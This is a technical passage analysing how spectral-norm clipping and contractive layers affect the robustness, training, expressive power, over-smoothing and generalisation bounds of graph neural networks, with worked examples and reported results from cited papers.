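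Suppose a classifier computes two class scores Wx with W = diag(4, 1). The input (x₁, x₂) gets the scores 4x₁ and x₂, so the decision boundary is the line x₂ = 4x₁. Clipping the singular values at 1 turns W into the identity matrix and moves the boundary to x₂ = x₁. Dividing W by 4 also reduces its spectral norm to 1 but doesn't move the boundary. The table gives the distance to the boundary for two inputs, with the certified radius in brackets.

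| W | Spectral norm | x = (1, 0) | x = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, diag(4, 1) | 4 | 0.97 (0.71) | 0.24 (0.18) |
| Divided by 4, diag(1, 0.25) | 1 | 0.97 (0.71) | 0.24 (0.18) |
| Clipped, diag(1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 (0.71) | 0.71 (0.71) |

Clipping almost triples the distance for (0, 1) and reduces it by about a quarter for (1, 0). The certified radius for (1, 0) stays at 0.71 even though the input has become easier to attack, because the original certificate underestimated the distance.

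For any linear classifier, a point with margin m between classes y and j lies at distance m/‖d‖ from the boundary between them, where d is the difference between their weight vectors. Clipping increases this distance when the margin shrinks by a smaller factor than ‖d‖. In the example, ‖d‖ falls from √17 to √2, a factor of 2.9. The margin of (0, 1) stays at 1, so its distance grows by that factor. The margin of (1, 0) falls from 4 to 1, a factor of 4, so its distance shrinks.

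Clipping helps an input whose class depends mainly on directions with small singular values, because an attacker can no longer exploit the strongly amplified directions. For example, an attacker who starts from (0, 1) and can change only x₁ must raise it by 0.25 to reach the boundary before clipping, and by 1 afterwards. Clipping harms an input whose class depends on the clipped directions. An attacker who starts from (1, 0) and can change only x₂ must raise it by 4 before clipping, but only by 1 afterwards. If x₁ is a reliable feature and x₂ a noisy one, clipping makes the classifier more sensitive to the noise. Clipping can also cause errors by changing the predicted class, as it does for the input (1, 2), whose scores are 4 and 2 before clipping and 1 and 2 afterwards.

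The same rule applies to a GCN with one layer. If âᵤ is node u's row of Â, a feature change ΔX changes the gap between two classes by âᵤ ΔX d, and the distance to the boundary is m/(‖âᵤ‖‖d‖). Clipping does not change âᵤ, but the graph still affects whether clipping helps, because the margin depends on âᵤX, the weighted sum of features over the node and its neighbours. With W = diag(4, 1), clipping helps a node if this sum is close to a positive multiple of (0, 1) and harms it if the sum is close to one of (1, 0).

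With several layers, clipping can even amount to uniform scaling. In the earlier example with weights diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2), each layer amplified the feature that the other suppressed. Clipping both at 1 gives diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1), which halves every score and changes no prediction. But the product bound falls from 4 to 1. A node's margin drops from 1.2 to 0.6, while the radius computed from the product bound rises from 0.21 to 0.42. The true distance to the boundary is unchanged, so the certificate improves only because the bound on L is tighter.

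If every singular value of a square weight matrix exceeds the cap, clipping sets them all to the cap, and the matrix becomes a scaled orthogonal one. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) trains GCNs with orthonormal weights to resist feature attacks.

### How a cap changes what the network learns

The examples so far involve clipping a network after training. A cap applied during training also affects where the boundary ends up, and its effect depends on the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which for two classes equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. Shrinking all the weights changes this loss but not the predictions.

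Suppose the training set consists of (1, 0) from the first class and (0, 1) from the second. The total loss is 0.33 for diag(4, 1), 0.89 for diag(1, 0.25) and 0.63 for the identity matrix. Under a cap of 1, the identity therefore has a lower loss than the rescaled matrix diag(1, 0.25), so training moves the boundary to the middle. Without a cap, training could more easily lower the loss by continuing to enlarge the weights, since diag(4, 4) has a loss of only 0.04.

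Mafi and colleagues' argument about uniform scaling is weaker when applied to spectral penalties. They expect the optimiser to reduce the penalty by shrinking all the weights towards zero, which they say degrades performance on both clean and attacked data. But their own argument implies that uniform scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. Cross-entropy also discourages uniform shrinking, because small margins raise the loss. And the penalty pushes down only the largest singular value, so it doesn't shrink all the weights equally.

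An unconstrained network can lower its loss indefinitely by scaling up its outputs. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives cross-entropy to zero on examples from at least two classes, the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. In their handwritten-digit experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. Some of this growth may be pure rescaling, which does not make a network easier to attack. A large Lipschitz constant is therefore weak evidence of fragility unless one also knows the margins.

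Once a cap rules out further scaling, the network can lower its loss only by changing the shape of its score function. Chiron and colleagues provide evidence that this matters in their study of calibration, the agreement between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Among image networks trained under different caps, calibration was best at a Lipschitz constant of about 32. When they took a network trained with a constant of 1 and rescaled its scores afterwards, calibration was best at a factor of about 1.85. If the cap only rescaled the scores, the two numbers should have matched. Chiron and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the lower accuracy of the network with a constant of 1.

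#### The temperature of the loss

Many implementations multiply the scores by a fixed number τ, the temperature, before the softmax inside the loss. Chiron and colleagues divide by τ instead, but multiplying, as Béthune and colleagues do, is simpler here. Multiplying the scores by τ has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the whole network by τ. A cap of 1 with τ = 20 therefore permits the same solutions as a cap of 20 with τ = 1. For a two-layer GCN without biases, setting τ = 20 is also equivalent to raising each layer's cap from 1 to √20 ≈ 4.5. It is therefore hard to tell how strongly a contractive constraint affects training without knowing the temperature.

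The default, τ = 1, can be far too low for a GCN. In the earlier Cora example with 20 words per paper and row-normalised features, the score vectors of a contractive two-layer network could have length at most 0.22. With seven topics, the softmax then gives the correct topic a probability of at most 17.5%, barely above the 14.3% of a uniform guess. With τ = 20, the maximum is about 95%.

A low temperature also changes which training examples matter. For two classes, an example with margin −m has e^(τm) times as much influence on the weights as one with margin m. A paper misclassified by 0.3 therefore has only 1.35 times the influence of a paper classified correctly by 0.3 at τ = 1, but about 400 times the influence at τ = 20. When τ is small, training keeps enlarging the margins of papers that are already correct instead of fixing the errors.

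In the limit as τ approaches zero, the network maximises the average margin, with misclassified points contributing negative margins. Béthune and colleagues show that this can produce a nearly useless classifier. In their example, the points lie on a line, with one class at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The score function with the largest average margin rises by 3 from each point of the first class to the next point of the second, but can fall by at most 1 before the next point of the first. The score therefore rises overall, so no single threshold separates the classes. With 20 points per class, this function's accuracy cannot exceed 52.5%, although another function with the same Lipschitz constant classifies every point correctly.

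Raising the temperature τ makes the trained network more accurate but less robust. On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues obtained a range of trade-offs between accuracy and robustness by changing only the loss parameters. After tuning, a small network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy. They partly blame the default temperature for the low accuracy that other researchers had reported for such networks. Comparing a contractive GCN with an ordinary one has the same problem if both use τ = 1, because the comparison then measures the effect of an untuned loss as well as that of the constraint.

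Adjusting the temperature cannot always produce large margins, because a network with Lipschitz constant L has a margin of at most √2·L times the input's distance to the decision boundary. If two classes lie close together, a small L makes their margins small under any loss. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) similarly argues that the limited complexity of Lipschitz networks makes large margins hard to achieve on all the training data. According to *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023), the Lipschitz constant may be large if the model separates the data well.

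Training can also target a margin directly. The loss of Chiron and colleagues subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score before the softmax, so the correct class has to outscore the others by more than ξ. If L is fixed at 1, an offset of √2·c has the same effect as the term that Tsuzuku and colleagues add to every wrong class to obtain a certified radius of c. Chiron and colleagues use calibration to set the cap. After each pass through the training data, they tighten it if the network is overconfident on held-out images and relax it if the network is underconfident. The cap converged to the same constant from four different starting values.

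### Penalising the change in the output

Mafi and colleagues propose to penalise how much the output changes under one particularly damaging feature perturbation, Δ. This perturbation shifts every node's features along the single direction that the product of the weight matrices amplifies most, with larger shifts at nodes that have more edges. The training loss for a two-layer GCN is

cross-entropy + λ‖W₁‖²_F + (α/n) Σᵤ (‖f(X + Δ)ᵤ − f(X)ᵤ‖² + ‖f(X − Δ)ᵤ − f(X)ᵤ‖²).

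Here f(X)ᵤ contains the class probabilities of node u, the sum runs over the n labelled nodes, and λ‖W₁‖²_F is ordinary weight decay. The loss includes both signs because ReLU can respond differently to an increase and a decrease. The norm of Δ rises from 0 to 10 over the first 50 passes through the training data, and training became erratic without this gradual increase. One step of power iteration updates Δ each time the weights change. Standard adversarial training needs more computation because it searches for a damaging input at every step.

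The objection that led to the new penalty also applies to it. Shrinking all the weights makes the class probabilities nearly uniform both with and without Δ, so the penalty goes to zero even though no prediction changes. Only the cross-entropy loss prevents this, as with a spectral penalty.

The two penalties are closely related. In the network without ReLUs, Δ changes the scores of node u by ‖Δ‖‖W‖√sᵤ, where sᵤ is node u's share of the total edge count, including self-loops. If the penalty used the squared change in the scores, it would equal a constant times ‖W‖², the kind of penalty that Mafi and colleagues reject. The penalties differ because of ReLU and the softmax. When one class scores far above the others, a moderate change in the scores hardly affects its probability, so the penalty acts mainly on nodes whose predictions are uncertain.

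The table gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer GCNs on three citation graphs. The attack uses the same kind of perturbation as the penalty, with a Frobenius norm of 10, the largest budget tested.

| Graph | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, with penalty | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7 | 82.2 | 16.0 | 41.3 |
| CiteSeer | 69.9 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 33.2 |
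| PubMed | 78.1 | 75.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

On Cora and CiteSeer, the penalty's gains under attack are large compared with its losses of 0.5 and 1.7 points in clean accuracy. On PubMed, it gains 2.0 points under attack and loses 2.2 points on clean data. Mafi and colleagues suggest that the penalty accounts for the damaging feature direction but not for how the attack distributes changes over nodes. This doesn't fit their formula, in which Δ already includes that distribution. Graph size may explain the result better. PubMed has about seven times as many nodes as Cora, so a perturbation with the same total norm moves each labelled node less, which makes the penalty weaker for the same α.

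The strength of the attack also varies between experiments. In a test with a different training split, the same attack with the same budget left an undefended GCN with 65.4% accuracy on Cora, far above the 41.3% of the defended network in the table. A difference in feature scaling might explain this. If each paper in Cora has 20 words, the whole feature matrix has a norm of 233 with raw features but only 11.6 with row-normalised ones. A change of norm 10 would then be small compared with the raw features but almost as large as the row-normalised ones.

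Mafi and colleagues report the defended networks' accuracy only under their own attack, so these results do not establish robustness to feature attacks in general. They acknowledge that they did not test the defence against adaptive attacks in other directions. A stronger attack was already available to them. On undefended GCNs with the same budget, a standard gradient-based attack reduced accuracy by 23.0 points on Cora and 64.1 on PubMed, compared with 17.2 and 43.7 for their own.

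They also did not test the plain spectral penalty. They rejected it based only on the scaling argument, so the experiments do not show whether it would have done worse than the output penalty.

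## What contractive layers cost in expressive power

Limiting a network's weights may also limit what the network can compute. Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof say that clipping does not reduce expressive power, but that term can refer to which graphs a network can tell apart, which functions it can fit, or how much of the input is left after many layers. Contractive weights do not reduce a network's ability to tell graphs apart if the arithmetic is exact, and they reduce its ability to fit functions only a little if the task is classification. However, much of the input can be lost over many layers, because a deep GCN with contractive weights averages away the differences between nodes.

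### Which graphs a network can tell apart

The usual benchmark for expressive power is the Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test, which checks whether two graphs are the same up to the order of their nodes. Each node starts with a colour representing its features. In each round, every node takes a new colour that encodes its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours, including repeats. If the two graphs ever contain different collections of colours, they are different; otherwise the test is inconclusive.

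When all features equal 1, the WL test separates a ring of four nodes from a complete graph of four nodes, in which every node is connected to every other. The colours differ after one round, because every node has two neighbours in the ring and three in the complete graph. But the test never separates a ring of six nodes from two triangles with the same features, because every node in both has two neighbours. *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024) explains that a message-passing network can separate two graphs only if the WL test can. GraphConv can match the test with suitable weights.

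Clipping lowers the large singular values of a weight matrix W but never turns a positive one into zero. The clipped matrix therefore has the same rank as W and still maps two vectors to different outputs whenever W does. ReLU can then make those outputs equal, even when it keeps the outputs of W distinct. For example, let W have the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), which give it singular values 4 and 1. W maps the inputs (1, −0.5) and (1, −0.4) to (1.75, 0.25) and (1.90, 0.50), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Clipping the singular values at 1 turns W into the identity matrix, and ReLU then gives (1, 0) for both inputs.

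Uniform scaling avoids this problem because it can make every layer of a bias-free network contractive and change only the scale of the output. Contractive GraphConv networks as a class can therefore separate the same pairs of graphs as unrestricted ones, at least up to any fixed graph size.

This requires the same weights for all graphs. If GraphConv is instead clipped separately for each graph, with the allowance split equally between the two weight matrices, the outputs can become identical. For a single feature, the self-weight is then at most 0.5, and the neighbour weight is at most 0.25 on the ring and 0.167 on the complete graph. With all weights at their limits, every node outputs 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1 on the ring and 0.5 + 3 × 0.167 = 1 on the complete graph. With the smaller neighbour limit on both graphs, the ring's nodes output 0.83, while the complete graph's nodes still output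 1.

A GCN with the normalised matrix Â cannot separate these two graphs, whatever its weights. Multiplying by Â leaves a feature of 1 at every node unchanged in both graphs, because the normalisation cancels the number of neighbours. The normalisation that gives GCNs their convenient threshold for contractivity therefore reduces their expressive power even before any clipping.

#### A distance between graphs

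A network's outputs for two graphs can differ in theory but be too close to be useful. Davidson and Dym note that rounding can make them identical on a computer. To judge how well a network separates two graphs, we need to know how different the graphs themselves are.

*Tree Mover's Distance* (Chuang and Jegelka, 2022) measures this with computation trees. A node's tree has the node at its root, its neighbours as children, their neighbours as grandchildren, and so on. The distance between two trees is the distance between their root features plus a level-dependent weight times the smallest total distance from pairing the subtrees of one root with those of the other. Distances between subtrees are defined the same way. If one root has fewer children, blank trees with zero features make the numbers equal. The tree mover's distance between two graphs is the smallest total distance from pairing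 all the trees of one with all the trees of the other.

For the ring and the complete graph with two-level trees and a weight of 1, all the roots match, but each tree of the complete graph has one extra child. Matching each extra child with a blank tree adds 1 to the distance, so the total over the four nodes is 4. The GraphConv layer with the shared limit, followed by a sum over the nodes, outputs 3.33 and 4, a difference of 0.67.

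Chuang and Jegelka prove that if the WL test separates two graphs after L rounds, their tree mover's distance with L + 1 levels is positive. They also bound the Lipschitz constant of message-passing networks with respect to this distance, which covers changes to features and edges together. A support vector machine using this distance reached 92.2% accuracy on MUTAG, compared with 89.4% for a GIN. On a set of proteins, it reached 75.2%, compared with 76.2% for the GIN. This suggests that graphs separated by a small distance often have the same label, so a classifier can give them similar outputs without losing much accuracy.

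#### How fast small differences disappear

Davidson and Dym ask for a lower bound as well as an upper one:

c · d(G, H)^β ≤ ‖f(G) − f(H)‖ ≤ C · d(G, H)

Here d is the distance between the graphs G and H, and c and C are positive constants. A function is lower Lipschitz if the left-hand inequality holds with β = 1, and lower Hölder if it holds with some larger β. With β = 3, halving the distance between two graphs can reduce the difference between their outputs to an eighth. The lower bound only has to hold on average over random weights, because a trained network may separate some pairs of graphs and not others.

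Their simplest example uses the sum over neighbours. Suppose one node's neighbours have features −ε and ε, and another's have −2ε and 2ε. Both pairs add up to zero, so a plain sum cannot separate them. If each feature first passes through ReLU(x − b) with a random b, the sums differ only when b lies between −2ε and 2ε. The probability of this and the size of the difference are both proportional to ε. The mean squared difference is therefore proportional to ε³ and its square root to ε^1.5, so β = 1.5.

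The exponent β grows with depth. With K layers, it is at least 1 + (K + 1)/2 for sums with ReLU and at least 2^(K+1) for sums with smooth activations such as tanh. For three layers, these bounds are 3 and 16. Ignoring constants, the outputs for the hardest pairs at a distance of 0.1 then differ by about 0.001 with ReLU and 10⁻¹⁶ with a smooth activation. The second difference is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

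Contractivity does not cause these exponents, because rescaling a bias-free ReLU network multiplies c and C by the same factor and leaves β unchanged. A network can also satisfy an upper Lipschitz bound and still separate inputs well. Davidson and Dym's SortMPNN, which sorts the neighbours' values and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list, is upper Lipschitz and, on average over its weights, lower Lipschitz at any depth.

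One experiment used pairs of trees built to be hard to distinguish with sum aggregation, although three rounds of the WL test separate them. GIN, GCN and GAT all reached 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while SortMPNN reached 100%. The advantage was much smaller on ordinary data. On MUTAG, SortMPNN scored 91.0% and GIN scored 89.4%, each with a standard deviation of about 6 points. None of these experiments limited the spectral norms of the weights.

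A classifier also doesn't need a lower bound for every pair of graphs. Such a bound forces the output to respond to differences that don't affect the label, including noise. Filters that separate nearby eigenvalues have the same conflict, as described earlier.

### Which functions a contractive network can fit

If two inputs on the same graph are at distance d, an L-Lipschitz network gives them score vectors that differ by at most L·d. Suppose they belong to different classes and the network classifies both correctly with a margin of at least m. Between the two inputs, the lead of one class over the other has to change by at least 2m. This lead can change by at most √2·L·d, so

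m ≤ L · d / √2.

Two inputs that differ in one raw word feature are a distance d = 1 apart, so a contractive network can give both of them a margin of at most 0.71. Both can then have a certified radius of at most d/2 = 0.5.

Small margins do not by themselves reduce accuracy, because the predicted class only needs the highest score. In classification, a small L therefore affects accuracy mainly through training, for example when the loss temperature is too low.

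Regression is different because the targets fix the scale of the output. Suppose the centre of the four-leaf star has to output the number of leaves that contain the word "gene". Changing all four leaves from 0 to 1 moves the input by 2 in Frobenius norm and the target by 4. The outputs of a contractive network differ by at most 2, so its error is at least 1 on one of the two inputs. In general, if two inputs at distance d have targets t and t′, a network with Lipschitz constant L has an error of at least (|t − t′| − L·d)/2 on one of them. Multiplying the output by 2 would remove this obstacle, but it could raise the Lipschitz constant of the whole network to as much as 2.

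Making every layer contractive is also more restrictive than making the whole network contractive. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but no bias-free ReLU network with contractive layers can compute it. The first layer multiplies x by several weights whose squares add up to at most 1. ReLU passes on the values with positive weights when x is positive and those with negative weights when x is negative. Later layers cannot enlarge either group, so the squares of the slopes on the two sides of zero add up to at most 1. The slopes of |x| are equal in size, so the closest the network can get in scale is about 0.71|x|, however deep it is. A classifier could compensate by lowering its threshold, but a regression model would need another way to restore the scale.

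### What is left after many layers

Over-smoothing, the tendency of node vectors to become indistinguishable as layers are added, is the most serious drawback of contractive layers in deep GCNs. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, prove a minimum rate of over-smoothing for a GCN with ReLU and no biases.

They define a subspace of uninformative feature matrices. In such a matrix, every feature is proportional to √dᵢ within each connected part of the graph, where dᵢ is node i's edge count including the self-loop. Two nodes in the same part with equal edge counts then have identical vectors. Let dist(X) be the distance in Frobenius norm from a feature matrix X to this subspace. Let s be the largest singular value of any weight matrix, and λ the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of Â other than 1. After l layers,

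dist(X_l) ≤ (sλ)^l · dist(X₀).

The proof bounds how much each step of a layer changes the distance. Multiplying by Â keeps the uninformative part of each feature and shrinks the rest to at most λ times its size. Multiplying by W combines the features without moving anything out of the subspace, and increases the distance by at most a factor of s. ReLU does not increase the distance, because the vectors that span the subspace have no negative entries. Oono and Suzuki say that extending the result to other activations, such as leaky ReLU, is far from trivial.

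For the three papers P, Q and R, the eigenvalues of Â are 1, 0.5 and −0.17, so λ = 0.5. P and R have the same number of edges, so repeated multiplication by Â makes them indistinguishable. Their "gene" features start at 1 and 0, then differ by 0.5 after one multiplication and by 0.001 after ten.

With self-loops, λ is below 1 on every graph, so the condition for a contractive GCN, s ≤ 1, guarantees this decay. With s = 1 and λ = 0.9, at most 35% of the initial distance remains after 10 layers and 0.5% after 50. On a connected graph, only information about the nodes' edge counts remains in the limit.

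The rate depends heavily on the graph. On Cora, λ is about 0.996, so the bound is still 83% of the initial distance after 50 layers and takes about 1,270 layers to reach 1%. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the ordinary GAT of Dasoulas and colleagues fell to 38% accuracy on Cora with 15 layers. Dense graphs mix much faster. In a random graph with 10,000 nodes where each possible edge exists with probability 0.5, Oono and Suzuki's formula guarantees decay with 99% probability for weight norms up to 2.6.

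#### Accuracy at different weight norms

Because Cora mixes so slowly, Oono and Suzuki added 2,495 random edges, which lowered λ to about 0.9. They then rescaled the weight matrices to different values of s. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The largest class contains 30.2% of the papers.

| Layers | s ≤ 1 | s = 1.05 | s = 3 | s = 10 | Not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
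| 1 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 55.2 | 63.2 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 31.9 | 26.7 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 32.6 |
| 9 | 26.1 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 44.3 | 31.9 |

The smallest setting is 1 in the paper's results and 0.5 in its method description, but the layers are contractive at either value. With three or more layers, these networks did no better than always predicting the most common class.

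Over-smoothing is probably not the only reason the contractive network did worse. With one layer, over-smoothing has hardly begun, but the contractive network was already 24 points behind the network with s = 10. Small weights also produce small scores, which may have contributed because the hyperparameter search did not include the temperature of the loss. The network with s = 10 still lost 19 points between one layer and nine, so large weights did not solve the problem of depth.

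The scaling argument from the previous section explains why s alone cannot determine a network's accuracy. Doubling all the weights of a bias-free network changes the bound from 0.9^l to 1.8^l but leaves every prediction the same. The size of the informative part relative to the uninformative part matters more, and scaling does not change this ratio. Oono and Suzuki measured the ratio in the networks' outputs on the altered Cora graph. The correlation between its logarithm and accuracy was 0.55, or 0.83 without the one-layer networks. They caution that s was also correlated with accuracy.

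### Vanishing gradients

Contraction can also make early layers learn very slowly. The gradient for an early layer contains the product of the Jacobians, or derivative matrices, of all later layers. If each Jacobian has a norm of at most 0.9, passing through 50 layers shrinks the gradient at least 190-fold.

In *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs*, Arroyo, Gravina and colleagues (2025) trace this problem and over-smoothing to the same cause. The Jacobian of a GCN layer without its activation is the matrix Wᵀ ⊗ Â from the proof of contractivity. Orthonormal weights alone cannot prevent the shrinkage, because the Jacobian still has the singular values of Â. With such weights, those values are 1, 0.5 and 0.17 for the three papers. Over ten layers without activations, they become 1, 0.001 and 0.00000002, so only the gradient along the uninformative direction passes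 back at full size.

Arroyo and colleagues also prove that if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most κ < 1 and maps zero to zero, the output of K layers on input X has norm at most κ^K‖X‖. As K grows, all node vectors shrink to zero, and so does the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between the vectors of connected nodes. They conclude that over-smoothing comes from contraction, not from convergence to the uninformative subspace.

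This conclusion is too strong for two reasons. First, the proof requires strict contraction, and a GCN with weight norms of exactly 1 can keep the uninformative part of its features at full size while the rest disappears, as Oono and Suzuki describe. Second, Dirichlet energy depends on scale. Halving all the weights of a ten-layer bias-free network divides the energy by about a million without changing any prediction, so low energy does not prove that information is missing. Unlike predictions, gradients depend on scale, so the argument about training is stronger than the argument about information.

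#### A memory term and its results

To keep gradients from vanishing, Arroyo and colleagues compute the new node vectors as ΛH + B·F(H), where H holds the old vectors, F is an ordinary GNN layer, and Λ and B are fixed matrices. Λ has eigenvalues near 1 and carries the old vectors forward. B has eigenvalues near 0.1, which limits how much each layer adds. They tested this design on small synthetic graphs by having the network predict the diameter, the shortest paths from one node, and each node's eccentricity (its distance to the farthest node). The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a decrease of 1 means the error is ten times smaller. Each row adds one change to the row above.

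| Model | Diameter | Shortest paths | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| With memory term | −2.43 | −2.82 | −2.25 |
| With eigenvalues of Λ near 1 | −2.44 | −3.59 | −2.26 |
| With direct links to distant nodes | −3.08 | −3.60 | −4.27 |

The memory term brought most of the improvement. Moving its eigenvalues close to 1 helped substantially only with shortest paths.

Tasks like these need information from distant nodes, which contractive GCN layers transmit poorly. In a long ring, every entry of Â for connected nodes is 1/3. After five layers, a change at one node can reach a node five steps away by only one path, so with contractive weights at most (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, of the change gets through. Weights with norm 3 could offset this loss. Arroyo and colleagues' network performed worse on a task that sends information across a ring when they made it shrink its signals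 more strongly.

The evidence from real molecules is less clear. On a benchmark for predicting peptide function, Arroyo and colleagues report an average precision of 60.9% for a GCN and 69.0% for their network with a similar number of parameters. But Davidson and Dym report 68.6% for a GCN on the same benchmark, which leaves almost no gain. On a related benchmark for predicting the peptides' structural properties, the best version of Arroyo and colleagues' network had an error of 0.258, compared with 0.246 for Davidson and Dym's GCN, and that version did not have the eigenvalues of Λ near 1. The training setups differed, so these comparisons are not direct, but they suggest that a poorly tuned baseline can make over-smoothing look more important than it is.

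### Keeping the input in a deep network

The easiest way to avoid over-smoothing is to use few layers. With s = 1 and λ = 0.9, the bound allows up to 81% of the informative part to remain after two layers. For citation graphs, a contractive network probably loses little by being shallow, since the best ordinary GAT that Dasoulas and colleagues tested on Cora had only two layers.

Residual connections slow the decay. A plain residual connection can make a contractive layer expansive, but the weighted average (1 − h)X + hσ(ÂXW) keeps it contractive. Oono and Suzuki compare residual connections to a random walk that sometimes stays in place, which still converges but more slowly. With W equal to the identity, nonnegative features and h = 0.1, the component along an eigenvector of  with eigenvalue 0.9 is multiplied by 0.99 at each layer, so 61% of it remains after 50 layers, compared with 0.5%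 without the residual connection. They also cite a 56-layer GNN with residual connections that performed well, and say that their theory does not fully explain it.

Returning to the original features X₀ at every layer prevents the collapse altogether:

X_(l+1) = σ((1 − a)ÂX_lW + aX₀)

A deep network can be contractive without over-smoothing. If ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and a lies between 0 and 1, the network is contractive in X₀ at any depth, because each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to X₀ is at most (1 − a) times the previous layer's, plus a. With W equal to the identity, nonnegative features and a = 0.1, the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9 keeps at least 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 53% of its initial size, however many layers there are.

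GraphConv's separate self-weight W₁ can also preserve a node's own features, but the clipping rule weakens this effect. If the rule caps ‖W₁‖ at 0.5, the part of the signal that travels only through self-weights shrinks by at least half in every layer, so at most 0.1% remains after ten layers. In the earlier star example, with W₁ = diag(1, 0) and W₂ = diag(0, 0.5), a nonnegative first feature passes unchanged through any number of layers. The rule forbids these weights even though the layer is contractive.

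Norm-preserving layers are designed to keep all the singular values of the Jacobian near 1, not just those of the weight matrix. Arroyo and colleagues examined three existing designs of this kind and found that the Dirichlet energy stayed stable as layers were added. But such layers don't damp noise the way strictly contractive layers do. The design Arroyo and colleagues propose does not guarantee contractivity either. With ‖Λ‖ = 1, ‖B‖ = 0.1 and a contractive layer F, its Lipschitz bound is 1.1 per layer and about 45 for 40 layers.

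## Generalisation bounds that depend on spectral norms

Limiting a network's weights reduces the range of functions it can fit, which makes it less able to memorise its training data. This might improve predictions on new graphs even without adversarial attacks. The generalisation gap is the error rate expected on new data minus the error rate on the training data. For example, a network that misclassifies 2% of its training graphs and 25% of new ones has a gap of 23 percentage points. Several theorems bound this gap by an expression that grows with the spectral norms of the weights. However, at realistic sample sizes the bounds computed so far are far above 100%, the largest possible gap, so they don't show that smaller norms help.

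### Why sensitivity matters for new data

A small Lipschitz constant with respect to the input helps generalisation if new inputs resemble the training inputs. If the network classifies a training input correctly with certified radius r, it also correctly classifies every new input that has the same label and lies within distance r of that training input. With hundreds of features, few new inputs lie that close.

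Most of the theorems rely instead on sensitivity to the weights. If random noise in the weights leaves the predictions unchanged, the exact values of the weights matter little, so they can't store much detail about individual training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds formalise this by comparing a prior distribution over weights, chosen before seeing the data, with a distribution centred on the trained weights. If both are normal with standard deviation σ and the prior is centred at zero, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where w is the vector of all the weights. With m training examples, the bound on the generalisation gap is roughly √(KL/m), so it halves if the network can tolerate twice as much noise. The trained network stays deterministic, since the noise is only a tool for the proof, as *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points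 out.

The spectral norms of a network's weights bound how much its output changes when noise is added to those weights. In a bias-free GCN, changing one layer's weights by 1% of their spectral norm changes the output by at most 1% of the product of all the layers' spectral norms and the size of the input. The same product of spectral norms also bounds the output's sensitivity to changes in the input features.

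### A bound for graph classification

Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, study networks that assign a class to a whole graph. Their GCN averages the final node vectors and applies one more weight matrix. The training graphs are independent draws from the same distribution as the new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new graphs is at most

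(training margin error) + O(√((K + ln(ml/δ)) / (γ²m))), where

K = B² · d^(l−1) · l² · h · ln(lh) · ∏‖Wᵢ‖² · Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖²).

The training margin error is the share of training graphs for which the correct class does not outscore every other class by more than γ. The table describes the other factors and how they affect the main term, √K/(γ√m).

| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the main term |
|---|---|---|
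| m | Number of training graphs | Falls as 1/√m |
| γ | Required margin | Falls as 1/γ |
| ∏‖Wᵢ‖ | Product of the spectral norms | Proportional |
| Σ(‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖²) | How evenly each layer spreads its strength over directions | Grows as the square root |
| d | Largest number of neighbours, plus 1 | Grows as d^((l−1)/2) |
| l | Number of layers, including the last | Proportional, apart from its effect on other factors |
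| h | Largest layer width | Grows slightly faster than √h |
| B | Length of the longest node feature vector | Proportional |

The proof sets σ so that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes no class score by more than γ/4. The difference between any two class scores then changes by at most γ/2. A larger product of norms requires a smaller σ, which raises the KL divergence and hence the bound.

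#### The bound for 1,002 protein graphs

Liao and colleagues' experiments include PROTEINS, a dataset with 1,002 training graphs in which no node has more than 25 neighbours. Their smaller networks on this dataset have depth l = 2 and width h = 128. If each weight matrix in a GCN of this size has only one nonzero singular value, the sum of ratios takes its smallest possible value, 2.

Since ‖Â‖ = 1, the score vector of a graph has length at most B∏‖Wᵢ‖, so no graph's margin exceeds √2·B∏‖Wᵢ‖. If the margin γ is larger than this, every training graph counts as an error. Setting γ to this maximum and using the constants from the proof gives a main term of about 285. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Getting the main term below 1 would take about 81 million training graphs. These figures ignore the proof's rounding of the norms, which changes the main term by at most a factor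 of 2 here.

Shrinking the weights does not tighten the bound, because the spectral norms appear in both K and the largest possible γ, and so cancel. If γ stays fixed while the weights shrink, the main term falls, but the training margin error rises to 1. Liao and colleagues use this fact in their proof to discard networks with very small weights.

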